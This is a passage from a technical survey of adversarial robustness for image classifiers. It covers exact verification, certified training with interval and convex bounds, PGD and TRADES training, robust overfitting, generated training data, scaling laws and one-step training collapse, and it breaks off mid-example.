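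The 35 searches are not a random sample, because Reluplex tended to finish on the ordinary network when the adversarial example was close. The Carlini–Wagner distance there averaged 0.042 for the searches it finished and 0.063 for all 90. If we include the unfinished searches, using the best distance each found before time ran out, the average rises from 0.061 on the ordinary network to 0.203 on the adversarially trained one, a factor of 3.3. This comparison is less exact but covers all the chosen digits.

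In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training brought the nearest image with the chosen label closer, by 12.8% on average, so the overall average includes some losses. But ρ did not necessarily fall for those digits, because another wrong label may have been nearer all along.

Some of the attack's errors were also much larger than its average. For one image of a 9, the true nearest adversarial examples for the adversarially trained network were 21% to 47% closer to the original than those the attack found. Carlini and colleagues found that in such cases gradient descent had first moved away from the best image and then settled on a worse one. A small step towards the best image was enough to correct its course, but random steps helped little.

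They also counted how many ReLUs switched on or off between each digit and its adversarial image. The counts did not differ significantly between the two networks, even though the distances were much longer in the adversarially trained one. This agrees with Sotoudeh and Thakur's finding that robust networks have fewer linear pieces over a given distance.

These results apply to training that generates new adversarial images as the network changes. The LeNet experiment used a fixed set of images in each round, so its 30% improvement still has not been confirmed by a comparable exact check.

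### Other work with solver-made images

An exact solver could also supply the training images, but this takes a lot of computation. Fischetti and Jo (2017), in *Deep Neural Networks as 0-1 Mixed Integer Linear Programs*, computed adversarial digits for networks with 24 to 70 hidden units. They minimised the sum of all pixel changes and required the wrong label's score to be at least 20% higher than any other. Changing two or three well-chosen pixels was often enough. When they limited each pixel's change to 0.2, the solver had to alter more pixels.

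Fischetti and Jo did no retraining. They noted that their formulation cannot train a network directly, because the unknown weights would be multiplied by unknown unit outputs, making the problem nonlinear. One could still alternate between a solver and ordinary training, as Bastani and colleagues did, but this might take too long. On the network with 70 hidden units, the solver averaged 171 seconds per digit on a notebook computer and did not finish within five minutes for a third of the digits. At that rate, one pass over the MNIST training set would take 119 days. Region search needed about 1.5 seconds per digit on the much larger LeNet.

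Later work on counterexample-guided repair does retrain on images from a verifier. The verifier looks for an input that breaks a requirement, the network trains on it, and the cycle repeats. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023) applies this to an MNIST classifier, among other networks, and compares verifiers that stop at any violation with those that find the worst one. Finding the worst violation has theoretical advantages, but few verifiers can do it. Region search looks for the nearest violation instead. Training on that image corrects the network where it first fails, but may leave it just as wrong at larger perturbations within the same budget.

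## Can training cover every image in the neighbourhood at once?

Retraining corrects a network on the images that an attack has found, but other adversarial examples may remain. Certified training instead computes limits on the scores that any image within the budget could produce, and adjusts the weights until those limits rule out a wrong label. On CIFAR-10, this now proves robustness for about 65% of test images at a budget of 2/255. At 8/255, the best figures are 36% to 42%, and the networks mislabel nearly half of the unaltered images.

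The bound comes from convex relaxation, which encloses all the scores the network could produce in a larger convex set. Region search narrows the constraints to find adversarial images, whereas relaxation loosens them to prove that none exists. If no point in the larger set gives a wrong label, the image has no adversarial example within the budget. The calculation is then a certificate and gives a lower bound on ρ, which no attack can provide. If some point does give a wrong label, the question stays open, because there may be no actual image that produces those scores.

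### Turning a ReLU into a triangle

Suppose that changes within the budget can move a ReLU's input z anywhere between l and u. If l and u have the same sign, the unit is linear over the whole range and needs no relaxation. Otherwise its output a follows a bent line from (l, 0) through (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex set that contains this line is the triangle with those three corners:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l)

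With l = −1 and u = 1, the triangle includes the point (0, 0.5), but a ReLU with input 0 outputs 0, not 0.5. The mixed-integer program of Tjeng and colleagues excludes such points by using a variable that must be either 0 or 1. If that variable can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints give the triangle again.

Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, trained networks on this relaxation. For each wrong class, they used a linear program to minimise the correct class's lead over it, subject to the triangles and the equations for the layers. If the smallest lead is positive for every wrong class, the image has a certificate.

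Running a solver for every image and class at every training step would take far too long. Wong and Kolter instead used the dual problem, a second linear program in which every permitted solution, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the lead. They showed that the dual has nearly the same form as backpropagation, so one backward pass produces a bound. Backpropagation multiplies by 1 for an active unit and 0 for an inactive one. The modified pass does the same, but multiplies by u / (u − l) for a unit that could be either, where l and u are the lower and upper limits on the unit's input. The same procedure, applied layer by layer, computes these limits.

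Training then uses the guaranteed leads in the cross-entropy loss in place of the actual ones. The resulting loss is an upper bound on the worst loss within the budget, whereas the loss at a PGD image is a lower bound. Ordinary gradient descent can minimise this upper bound.

On MNIST with a budget of 0.1, the trained network misclassified 1.80% of unaltered digits and 4.11% under PGD. The bound proved that no attack could push the error above 5.82%, so the true worst-case error lies between 4.11% and 5.82%. An ordinarily trained network had an error of 1.07% on unaltered digits and 81.68% under PGD, and the method could certify none of its digits. Robust training raised the error on unaltered images more on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the same format, from 9.36% to 21.73%. Training the digit classifier took about five hours, which Wong and Kolter estimated was two to three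 orders of magnitude longer than ordinary training.

### Intervals for the two-pixel network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) is cruder but takes much less computation. It records only the lowest and highest values for each unit. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it uses the lowest value of every input with a positive weight and the highest value of every input with a negative weight. It then applies the ReLU to both ends of the interval. *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) credits the method to two groups working in 2018 and notes that it underlies most certified training.

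The network with two pixels from the account of region search shows how much this loses:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

s = h₁ + h₂ − 0.4

At the image (1, 0.5), both ReLUs have an input of 0.5. With a budget of ε, each pixel can move by ε, so each of these inputs lies between 0.5 − 2ε and 0.5 + 2ε. As long as ε is at most 0.25, neither can become negative, and adding the two lowest values gives

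s ≥ 2(0.5 − 2ε) − 0.4 = 0.6 − 4ε.

The true minimum is 0.6 − 2ε, because s equals 2x₁ − 1.4 wherever both units are active.

| Budget ε | Interval for h₁ and for h₂ | Interval bound on s | True lowest s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 0.10 | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.15 | 0.2 to 0.8 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 0.20 | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 |

Intervals therefore certify only budgets below 0.15, half the true distance of 0.3. The attacker has to raise the second pixel to minimise h₁ and lower it to minimise h₂. No image does both, but reducing each unit to an interval discards the fact that the two depend on the same pixel.

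The triangle relaxation keeps that link and certifies every budget below 0.3. It is exact here because both ReLUs add to the score, so only the lower edges of the triangles matter, and these coincide with the ReLU. Wong and Kolter's faster bound replaces the two lower edges with a single line and certifies budgets up to about 0.286.

### Why looser bounds often train better

Training with a tighter bound does not always certify more images. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained the same MNIST network with several relaxations and a test budget of 0.3. Training with intervals certified 86.8% of the digits, compared with 69.8% for the relaxation of Wong and Kolter and 70.2% for CROWN, a linear relaxation and the tightest one tested.

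Jovanović and colleagues proved that when one relaxation is always at least as tight as another, training with it would certify at least as many images if the optimiser were perfect. One of the relaxations they tested is provably tighter than intervals, yet training with it certified only 83.7% of images, fewer than training with intervals. The optimiser must therefore have failed to find the best weights.

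They identified two causes. Some relaxations make the training loss jump. For a ReLU that could be active or inactive, CROWN uses the lower bound a ≥ 0 if −l is at least u, and a ≥ z otherwise. If l is −1 and a tiny change in the weights moves u from 0.99 to 1.01, the lower bound on the output at z = −1 drops from 0 to −1, and the gradient does not reflect this drop. Other relaxations have a continuous loss that bends sharply as the weights change, so a gradient step often overshoots. Intervals avoid both problems. *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations* (2024) supports this explanation, since smoothing the loss made the tighter relaxations usable.

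Training also changes how loose the intervals are. In the small example, a network with the score 2·ReLU(x₁) − 1.4 gives the same scores near the image but does not use the second pixel, so intervals certify it up to 0.3. Training on interval bounds favours weights like these, where few contributions have to cancel. It also rules out many networks that are accurate and robust but hard to bound, which is a likely reason for the loss of clean accuracy. In theory, the restriction need not be severe. Jovanović and colleagues cite a proof that networks certified by intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired, but the proof does not provide a way to train them.

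### Mixing attacks with bounds

Most recent methods use a training loss somewhere between the attack's underestimate and the interval method's overestimate. Take the two-pixel network with a budget of 0.2. An attack can lower the score to 0.2, while the interval bound is −0.2. The main methods combine these in different ways:

- SABR runs an attack and computes intervals only for a small box around the image it finds, shifted if necessary to stay within the budget. A box of radius 0.05 centred on (0.85, 0.5) gives a bound of 0.1.
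- MTL-IBP computes one loss from the attack and another from the intervals, and takes a weighted average with weight α on the interval loss.
- CC-IBP averages the scores first and then computes the loss. With α = 0.5 the averaged score is 0.
- TAPS uses intervals for the early layers and an attack on the later ones.

None of these losses is guaranteed to be at least as high as the true worst case, so a low value doesn't prove that the classifier is robust. After training, an exact verifier checks robustness by combining linear relaxations with case splits on ReLUs that could be either active or inactive. Researchers typically stop it after 600 or 1,000 seconds per image.

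Two methods from 2026 add a teacher, a network of the same design that has already had adversarial training. De Palma (2026) introduced CC-Dist in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*. It trains a student with CC-IBP while pulling the outputs of the student's second-to-last layer towards the teacher's. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced AD-CERT in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. It trains the student to match the teacher's class probabilities instead. The student receives the attacked image and the teacher receives the original, while a separate interval loss makes the student's robustness provable.

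On TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes, Melis and colleagues varied the weight on the intervals between 0.0005 and 0.05. As they lowered it, clean accuracy rose steadily. Certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network labels correctly and the verifier proves robust, rose at first and then fell sharply.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10

Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, re-tuned four of the older methods with an automated search. One of the four, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the inner layers and CROWN for the final scores. They list two networks for comparison with *CTBENCH* (2024), a benchmark for certified training, and with the methods' original papers. The table gives the more certifiable of the two. Each method trains a separate network for each budget.

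| Method | Results from | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 69.18% | 55.99% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
| CROWN-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 76.33% | 60.94% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| SABR | Kaulen and colleagues | 80.15% | 64.44% | 54.93% | 34.96% |
| MTL-IBP | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87% | 64.54% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
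| CC-Dist, mean of six runs | De Palma | 81.59% | 64.43% | 55.18% | 35.05% |
| AD-CERT | Melis and colleagues | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | Melis and colleagues | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

At 2/255, the newer methods have about nine points more certified accuracy than plain intervals, and higher clean accuracy too. At 8/255, eight years of work on ReLU networks have added only about half a point of certified accuracy. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to half a point as insignificant, because that was the largest standard deviation they saw between training runs, so the ranking of the ReLU methods at 8/255 is weak evidence that one is better than another.

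Such figures also usually come from settings chosen on the test images, as is customary in the field. Kaulen and colleagues followed this custom, but when they chose settings on held-out training images instead, the trade-offs were nearly always worse. They concluded that earlier evaluations had substantially overestimated performance. Results also depend on the implementation. Melis and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 64.60% for De Palma's method at 2/255, but got only 59.80% when they ran it in their own set-up with a different teacher.

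SortNet, the exception at 8/255, replaces ordinary ReLU layers with a design that limits its Lipschitz constant, the most any score can change per unit of change in the image. With a constant of 1 in the L∞ norm, a change of ε can lower the winning score by at most ε and raise another by at most ε, so the predicted class cannot change if the winning score leads by more than 2ε. Brau, Piras and colleagues stress in *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) that such a certificate needs only one forward pass. In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023), training on extra generated images raised SortNet's certified accuracy to 41.78%.

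Bounding the constant of an ordinary network after training works less well. In the two-pixel example, the constant of s is 2, which gives the exact distance, 0.6 / 2 = 0.3. The quick estimate multiplies the constants of the layers, 2 and 2, and certifies only 0.6 / 4 = 0.15, the same as the intervals. The constraint also has to hold everywhere within the budget. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (Khan, Gehring and Paaßen, 2026) penalised violations only at randomly sampled points, so it describes the resulting robustness as empirical, not certified.

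The loss of clean accuracy is clearest when a student is compared with its teacher, because the two have the same design. At 2/255, the AD-CERT student labelled 79.21% of unaltered pictures correctly and the teacher 88.67%. At 8/255, the student labelled 53.69% correctly and the teacher 73.55%, a gap of almost 20 percentage points.

The student may not be more robust than the teacher. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, the teacher's accuracy was 41.99% and the student's was 36.69%. The verifier failed to certify any of the first ten test images for the teacher, so the teacher's true robust accuracy could be anywhere up to 41.99%. The student's lies between 35.84% and 36.69%. A better verifier could therefore raise the student's certified accuracy by less than a percentage point, and any larger gain would require a more robust network.

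### What a certificate covers

A certificate holds against every attack within the stated norm and budget, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Unless the verifier has an error, no later test can lower a certified accuracy the way AutoAttack lowered many published robust accuracies.

A certificate proves that one network's label for one image is stable, but as Brau and colleagues point out, the network can be confidently wrong about that image. Certified accuracy excludes such images, but a system in use can't, because it doesn't know a new picture's true label. Certificates can still help it detect attacks. Suppose an attacker alters a correctly classified picture within the budget and changes its label. The original is then within the budget of the altered version and has a different label, so the altered version can't have a certificate. Wong and Kolter therefore proposed flagging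 every picture without one. This catches all such attacks, but also flags harmless pictures that the network cannot certify.

The guarantee carries over only weakly to other norms. An L∞ certificate for 8/255 covers every change with a Euclidean length of up to 8/255, or 0.031, while the usual L2 budget is 0.5. L2 certificates also guarantee little against L∞ changes. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) reports a CIFAR-10 network with a certified accuracy of 42.5% for L2 changes of up to 108/255. Spread evenly over an image's 3,072 values, a change of that length alters each by less than 2/255. Under an L∞ attack at 8/255, the network's accuracy was only 21.0%.

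The guarantee does not cover changes that a small norm can't describe. Wong and Kolter's examples were rotating or shifting a picture, and specially made glasses that fooled a face-recognition system.

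## How robust does training on multi-step attacks make a classifier?

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier has a robust accuracy of about 0% at the usual L∞ budget of 8/255. Training on multi-step attacks raised that to 45.8% in 2017 and to about 75% by 2025. The best networks reach about 44% on CIFAR-100 and a little under 60% on ImageNet, where the budget is half as large. Most of the progress since 2017 has come from more training images and computation, and less from new loss functions.

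### Why stored images go stale

The adversarial images stored for retraining were computed against the network's old weights, so they can become less effective as the weights change. For example, suppose a linear score has weights 0.5 and 0.1 on two pixels, each pixel can change by at most 0.1, and a positive score indicates the correct class. The worst change lowers both pixels by 0.1 and reduces the score by 0.06. If training then changes the second weight to −0.1, the stored change reduces the score by only 0.04, because lowering the second pixel now raises the score. A new attack would lower the first pixel and raise the second, reducing the score by 0.06 again, but the network doesn't train on that change until the next round.

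Mądry and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for attacking the current network at every step. Training is meant to lower the worst-case loss, so each update needs its gradient with respect to the weights. By Danskin's theorem, this equals the ordinary gradient computed at the worst permitted image for the current weights, with that image held fixed. An image that was worst for earlier weights does not give the gradient of the current worst-case loss.

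The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, but a ReLU network's loss is not smooth and PGD only approximates the maximum. The evidence that the method works anyway is that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

Generating new attacks for each training update is practical only because PGD is fast. Seven PGD steps need seven forward and backward passes before the update, so training takes roughly eight times as long as usual. Region search would be far too slow.

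### PGD as a stand-in for all gradient attacks

Mądry and colleagues wanted networks that resist more than one attack. Repeated PGD runs around an image had all ended at nearly the same loss, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find images with a much higher loss than PGD does. A network that resists PGD should then resist all such attacks. They compared this to cryptography, which protects against adversaries with limited computing time, not every conceivable adversary. They conceded that there might be isolated images with a much higher loss that gradient methods rarely find.

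Within the norm and budget used in training, the conjecture has held up fairly well. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD that is only about one percentage point above the AutoAttack figure. At large budgets, PGD can overestimate robust accuracy by much more, as Tjeng and colleagues showed with their exact solver.

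Mądry and colleagues found that network size mattered more for robustness than for ordinary accuracy. A simple boundary may be enough to separate two sets of points, but a boundary that keeps a whole cube around each point on the correct side has to bend more. Their smallest MNIST network had two convolutional layers, with two and four filters. It could learn the digits from unaltered images, but it gave every image the same label when trained against PGD. Repeatedly doubling the network's size lowered the loss on attacked images.

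The final MNIST network in "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" labelled 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. At a budget of 0.3, its accuracy was 93.2% under one run of 40 PGD steps and 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. An ordinarily trained network of the same design fell to 6.4% under FGSM alone. The CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, but the paper calls its robustness "still far from satisfactory".

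### The TRADES loss

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, looked for a way to control how much ordinary accuracy a network gives up for robustness. They split the network's error under attack, called the robust error, into the sum of two parts. The natural error is the share of images the network mislabels even when they are unaltered, and the boundary error is the share it labels correctly but that lie within ε of the decision boundary.

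Reducing either natural error or robust error can increase the other. For example, if the line from 0 to 1 is divided into stripes of width ε with alternating labels, a classifier that learns every stripe has no natural error. But every point lies within ε of a stripe with the other label, so the classifier's robust error is 100%. A classifier that gives all points the same label has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its output.

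Their training method, TRADES, minimises

loss(f(x), y) + β · max over x′ of loss(f(x), f(x′))

where f(x) is the network's output, x′ is any image within the budget, and β sets the balance (the original paper writes 1/λ). The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered image. The second measures how far an attack can move the output away from the output for that image, so it doesn't involve the correct label. PGD searches for the x′ that makes the second term largest. It has to start from a slightly shifted image, because at x itself the two outputs agree and the gradient is zero.

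On a small CIFAR-10 network, raising β in TRADES from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. Under 20 steps of PGD, a wide residual network trained with TRADES at β = 6 was 56.61% accurate, compared with 47.04% for Mądry and colleagues' network. Lengthening the attack to 1,000 steps lowered the TRADES network's accuracy only to 56.43%. The same network was more accurate under older attacks, scoring 61.4% against DeepFool and 81.6% against L-BFGS, so testing with L-BFGS alone would have overstated its robustness by 25 points. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey with a testing tool, reports that later work found gradient masking in TRADES under some settings.

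### Robust overfitting

Much of TRADES's lead depended on when training stopped. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and tested the network throughout training. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked at 56.8%, shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, and had fallen to 48.6% by the end, while the loss on attacked training images kept falling throughout. Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting. When they continued training a public ImageNet network, its robust accuracy fell from 37.3% to about 14.5%.

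Ordinary image classifiers rarely get worse with longer training, so researchers were used to training for as long as they could. The published TRADES result came from a copy of the network saved near the peak. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy was 49.4%. Their best saved copy from plain PGD training, with the same architecture and test attack as in the TRADES paper, scored 57.7%, about a point above the published TRADES result. Most of the nine-point improvement over the 2017 network therefore came from stopping early.

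Choosing the best copy by its score on the test images inflates that score, though only slightly here. On a smaller network, Rice and colleagues instead chose a copy using 1,000 images held back from the training set. That copy scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the best copy.

They then tried the standard remedies for overfitting. Robust accuracy peaked higher in larger networks but still declined afterwards. Penalizing large weights, blanking out part of each picture, and blending pairs of pictures did not clearly beat early stopping. Adding 500,000 extra pictures, labelled by an ordinary classifier, did beat it, and combining them with early stopping raised the smaller network's robust accuracy to 59.8%.

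### Why robust learning needs more images

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, had already suspected a shortage of data. Their CIFAR-10 network learned to label nearly all attacked training images correctly, but only 47% of attacked test images. It scored about 87% on unaltered test images, so it was mainly the robustness that failed to carry over to new images.

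They reproduced the effect in a problem simple enough to solve on paper. Each image has d values. Images in one class have mean θ and those in the other have mean −θ, where the entries of θ have a typical size of 1. Each value includes random noise with standard deviation σ, which grows in proportion to the fourth root of d, so in a large image the noise in any single pixel can be much larger than the signal.

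A linear classifier can use one training image, multiplied by its label of 1 or −1, as its weights. If the constant in σ is small enough, it labels 99% of new images correctly, because the signal adds up over the pixels while the noise mostly cancels. A typical score is about d. The attacker can shift this score by ε times the L1 norm of the weights. The noise doesn't cancel in that norm, so with one training image the shift is roughly ε·d·σ, which exceeds the score when ε·σ is above 1.

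Averaging n training images divides the noise in the weights by √n. For a small fixed ε, the classifier then becomes robust once n exceeds about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no other learning algorithm does much better. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d images, any classifier's expected robust accuracy is close to one half or lower. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. Because the constants are unknown, the result can't be used to predict how many real photographs are needed, but it shows that a training set can be large enough for ordinary accuracy and far too small for robust accuracy.

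MNIST is easier to defend than colour pictures because its pixels are nearly black or white. A network can round each pixel to the closer extreme and undo most small changes. Schmidt and colleagues showed that such a rounding step removes the need for extra data in a model with two-valued pixels. Adding the step to an MNIST network gave nearly the best robustness then known at a budget of 0.1. High robustness on MNIST is therefore weak evidence of robustness on colour pictures.

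### Generated training images

Nobody has millions of extra labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, but a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into pictures by removing the noise in small steps, can generate them. In 2023, Wang and colleagues generated up to 50 million pictures with diffusion models trained only on the original dataset, and added them to TRADES training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists the results beside those of an earlier kind of network trained without generated pictures. WRN stands for wide residual network, and the numbers after it give the network's depth and width. An epoch here is as long as one pass over the original training set.

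| Network | Generated pictures | Epochs | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | none | 200 | 84.62% | 55.27% |
| WRN-28-10 | 1 million | 800 | 91.43% | 63.96% |
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.44% | 67.31% |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.25% | 70.69% |

The networks and the length of training also change between rows, so the table can't isolate the effect of the pictures. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) controlled for both in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, training one design for 1,000 epochs each time and varying only the share of generated pictures. Under 40 steps of PGD, robust accuracy was 56.9% with only real pictures, 71.3% with an even mix, 73.8% with 90% generated pictures, and 73.6% with only generated pictures.

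Generated pictures help a surprising amount, given that the generator learned from the same 50,000 pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues found that robustness improved with the quality of the generated pictures, measured by how closely their statistics match those of real ones. Huang and colleagues doubt that quality is the main reason. They point to earlier evidence that generated pictures are easier to classify than real ones, and they found that networks trained on them need slightly fewer internal dimensions to keep their accuracy. Neither explanation is settled. Robust overfitting seems to be a smaller problem with so many pictures, because Wu and colleagues simply tested the last saved copy of each network and still beat the earlier record.

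### How far scale can go

Bartoldson and colleagues trained residual networks with 6 to 316 million weights on 5 to 100 million generated pictures, and fitted the loss under attack with a formula:

loss = A / Nᵖ + B / Dᑫ + E

N is the number of weights, D is the number of pictures, and the other letters are fitted constants. B and E depend on the quality of the pictures. Adding weights shrinks the first term and adding pictures shrinks the second, but neither changes E.

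According to the formula, the previous record network was too large for the number of images it was trained on. A network of 79 million weights, trained on more images with the same amount of computation, scored 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the older network of 267 million weights. The largest new network, trained on 500 million images, reached 73.71%.

The fitted curve levels off near 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Reaching about human performance would take 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 current graphics processors. This extrapolation goes many millions of times beyond the largest training run, so the time estimate and the exact ceiling deserve little trust. The slow rate of improvement within the tested range is better supported.

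To see why the curve might level off, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test pictures on which their best network failed. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions. A picture counted as valid if two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. 727 pictures were invalid. Some of these no longer showed a clear object. In 39% of the invalid pictures, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, for example when the attack had made a horse look like something else.

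If people correctly labeled every attacked picture except the invalid ones, their average accuracy on the full set would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the invalid pictures raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

The agreement between the two ceilings may be partly luck. The study used only three raters, who knew its purpose, and assumed without checking that they would label 7,371 of the pictures correctly. The raters also labelled fewer than nine in ten of the unaltered versions correctly, so some pictures were hard before any attack. The network had mislabelled 6.32% of unaltered test pictures, so 632 of its 2,629 failures needed no attack. Still, a budget of 8/255 evidently changes what some of these tiny pictures show, so a perfect score would require agreeing with labels that no longer fit.

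Even the best networks remain far from human vision in other ways. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* measured the number of dimensions filled by the images that a network assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, these images fill about 3,060 of the 3,072 available dimensions, while real pictures of one class fill about 20 at most. Across 18 networks, higher robust accuracy went with fewer dimensions, but even the most robust networks confidently assigned a class to vast numbers of images in which a person would see no object of that class.

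### Results in 2026

Wu and colleagues used vision transformers (ViTs), which divide a picture into small squares and learn how the squares relate. Their medium-sized ViT-B/2 scored 71.31% on CIFAR-10 after 2,000 epochs and 72.52% after 6,000. The larger ViT-L/2 reached 74.97% after 10,000. Longer training therefore produced much of the gain that the title credits to the architecture, though ViT-B/2 had a third as many weights as the 2023 record network and did slightly better.

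Huang and colleagues use the diffusion model again during training. An extra term in the loss trains the classifier to make its internal activations for an attacked picture resemble the diffusion model's activations for the original. The diffusion model is not needed after training, so the finished classifier is no slower. The gain on CIFAR-10 was 2.4 points without generated pictures and 0.7 points for a ViT-B/2 trained with 50 million of them. When they replaced the diffusion model with a network trained to classify noisy pictures, robust accuracy fell below the level reached without the extra term, so the diffusion model's training on noisy pictures does not by itself explain the benefit.

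The table gives recent results under AutoAttack at the usual L∞ budgets.

| Dataset | Network | Source | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | Bunzel | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-L/2 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 | Huang and colleagues | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-L/2 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
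| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | RobustBench | 75.22% | 42.67% |
| CIFAR-100 | ViT-B/2 | Huang and colleagues | 69.95% | 37.43% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-B | Huang and colleagues | 76.30% | 56.42% |
| ImageNet | ViT-B/16 | Huang and colleagues | 76.86% | 55.53% |

Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-100 figure is low partly because they used only one million generated images. For ImageNet, they started from a model that others had trained on a large image collection, and they added four million generated images. Both figures are below the 59.84% that Melamed and colleagues measured on one leaderboard network in 2024.

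*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher CIFAR-10 figure, 76.63%, for a network that was not trained on attacked images. But this network makes random choices while classifying, so the attack had to average its gradients over 20 runs. RobustBench excludes such networks, so the figure does not belong in the same ranking.

### When the attack is adapted to the network

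AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of deterministic networks. MeanSparse is a step added to a finished network that replaces internal values close to their average with that average. On the CIFAR-100 leaderboard, adding it to Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 raised the AutoAttack score from 42.67% to 44.78%, an apparent gain of two points without further training.

Replacing a range of values with a constant also removes the gradient over that range. An attacker who knows about the step can run it normally in the forward pass and use a smooth substitute when computing gradients. With this substitute, AutoAttack's two versions of PGD lowered the accuracy to 42.25%, below the original network's 42.66% under MALT, so there was no longer evidence of a gain.

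RobustBench invites such adapted attacks because new defences might otherwise become tuned to AutoAttack. The top CIFAR-10 entry in Bunzel's compilation also uses MeanSparse, so its AutoAttack score of 75.28% calls for the same caution. Wu and colleagues' 74.97% comes from a network without MeanSparse, but it is also only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

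## Why does training on one-step attacks collapse, and does enforcing linearity prevent it?

Training on FGSM images needs only one extra gradient per update, so it takes about twice as much compute as ordinary training, compared with about eight times as much for seven-step PGD. But plain FGSM training tends to collapse partway through. The loss becomes so sharply curved around each image that the single step ends at a point the network still classifies correctly, while multi-step attacks fool it on almost every image. Penalties that keep the loss nearly linear prevent this in most runs. The best one-step methods now match PGD training of the same small networks with about half the compute.

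### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) extended one-step training to ImageNet. They trained the Inception v3 network on 50 machines and replaced half of the 32 images in each batch with attacked versions. When all the changes were the same size, the network became robust only to that size, so they drew a new size of up to 16 grey levels for each image.

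When Kurakin and colleagues used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly labelled 76.6% of unaltered images but 88.7% of images attacked with a budget of 8 grey levels. The attack helped the network because FGSM computes its gradient from the correct label. The pattern it adds to the image therefore depends on that label, and a network can learn to recognise the pattern. Kurakin and colleagues called this label leaking. They also found it in the digit classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained in 2014, but there it affected only 79 of 10,000 test digits, too few to notice.

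They then switched to an attack that never uses the correct label and instead takes one step towards the class with the lowest score. After training on it, the network correctly labelled 77.3% of unaltered images and 73.4% of attacked ones, so label leaking had disappeared. However, *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even with attacks that did not use the true labels, and argues that it is a natural result of adversarial training. If so, hiding the label from the attack does not remove the cause.

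Training on the new attack didn't solve the larger problem either. At 8 grey levels, a network trained this way was 74.5% accurate under the one-step attack but only 3.0% under a version with many small steps. An ordinarily trained network scored 1.8% under the many-step version, so the training gave almost no protection against it.

### Gradient masking

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* why one-step training can go wrong. One-step training measures the loss only at the point where the single step lands. That loss is low if no permitted change to the image can do much harm, which is the intended result. But it is also low if the loss curves so strongly near the image that following the tangent produces a weak attack. A flexible enough network can satisfy the training objective either way.

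A score with one input shows the unwanted solution. Let the image be at t = 0, let the attacker move up to 1 in either direction, and let a positive score mean the correct class:

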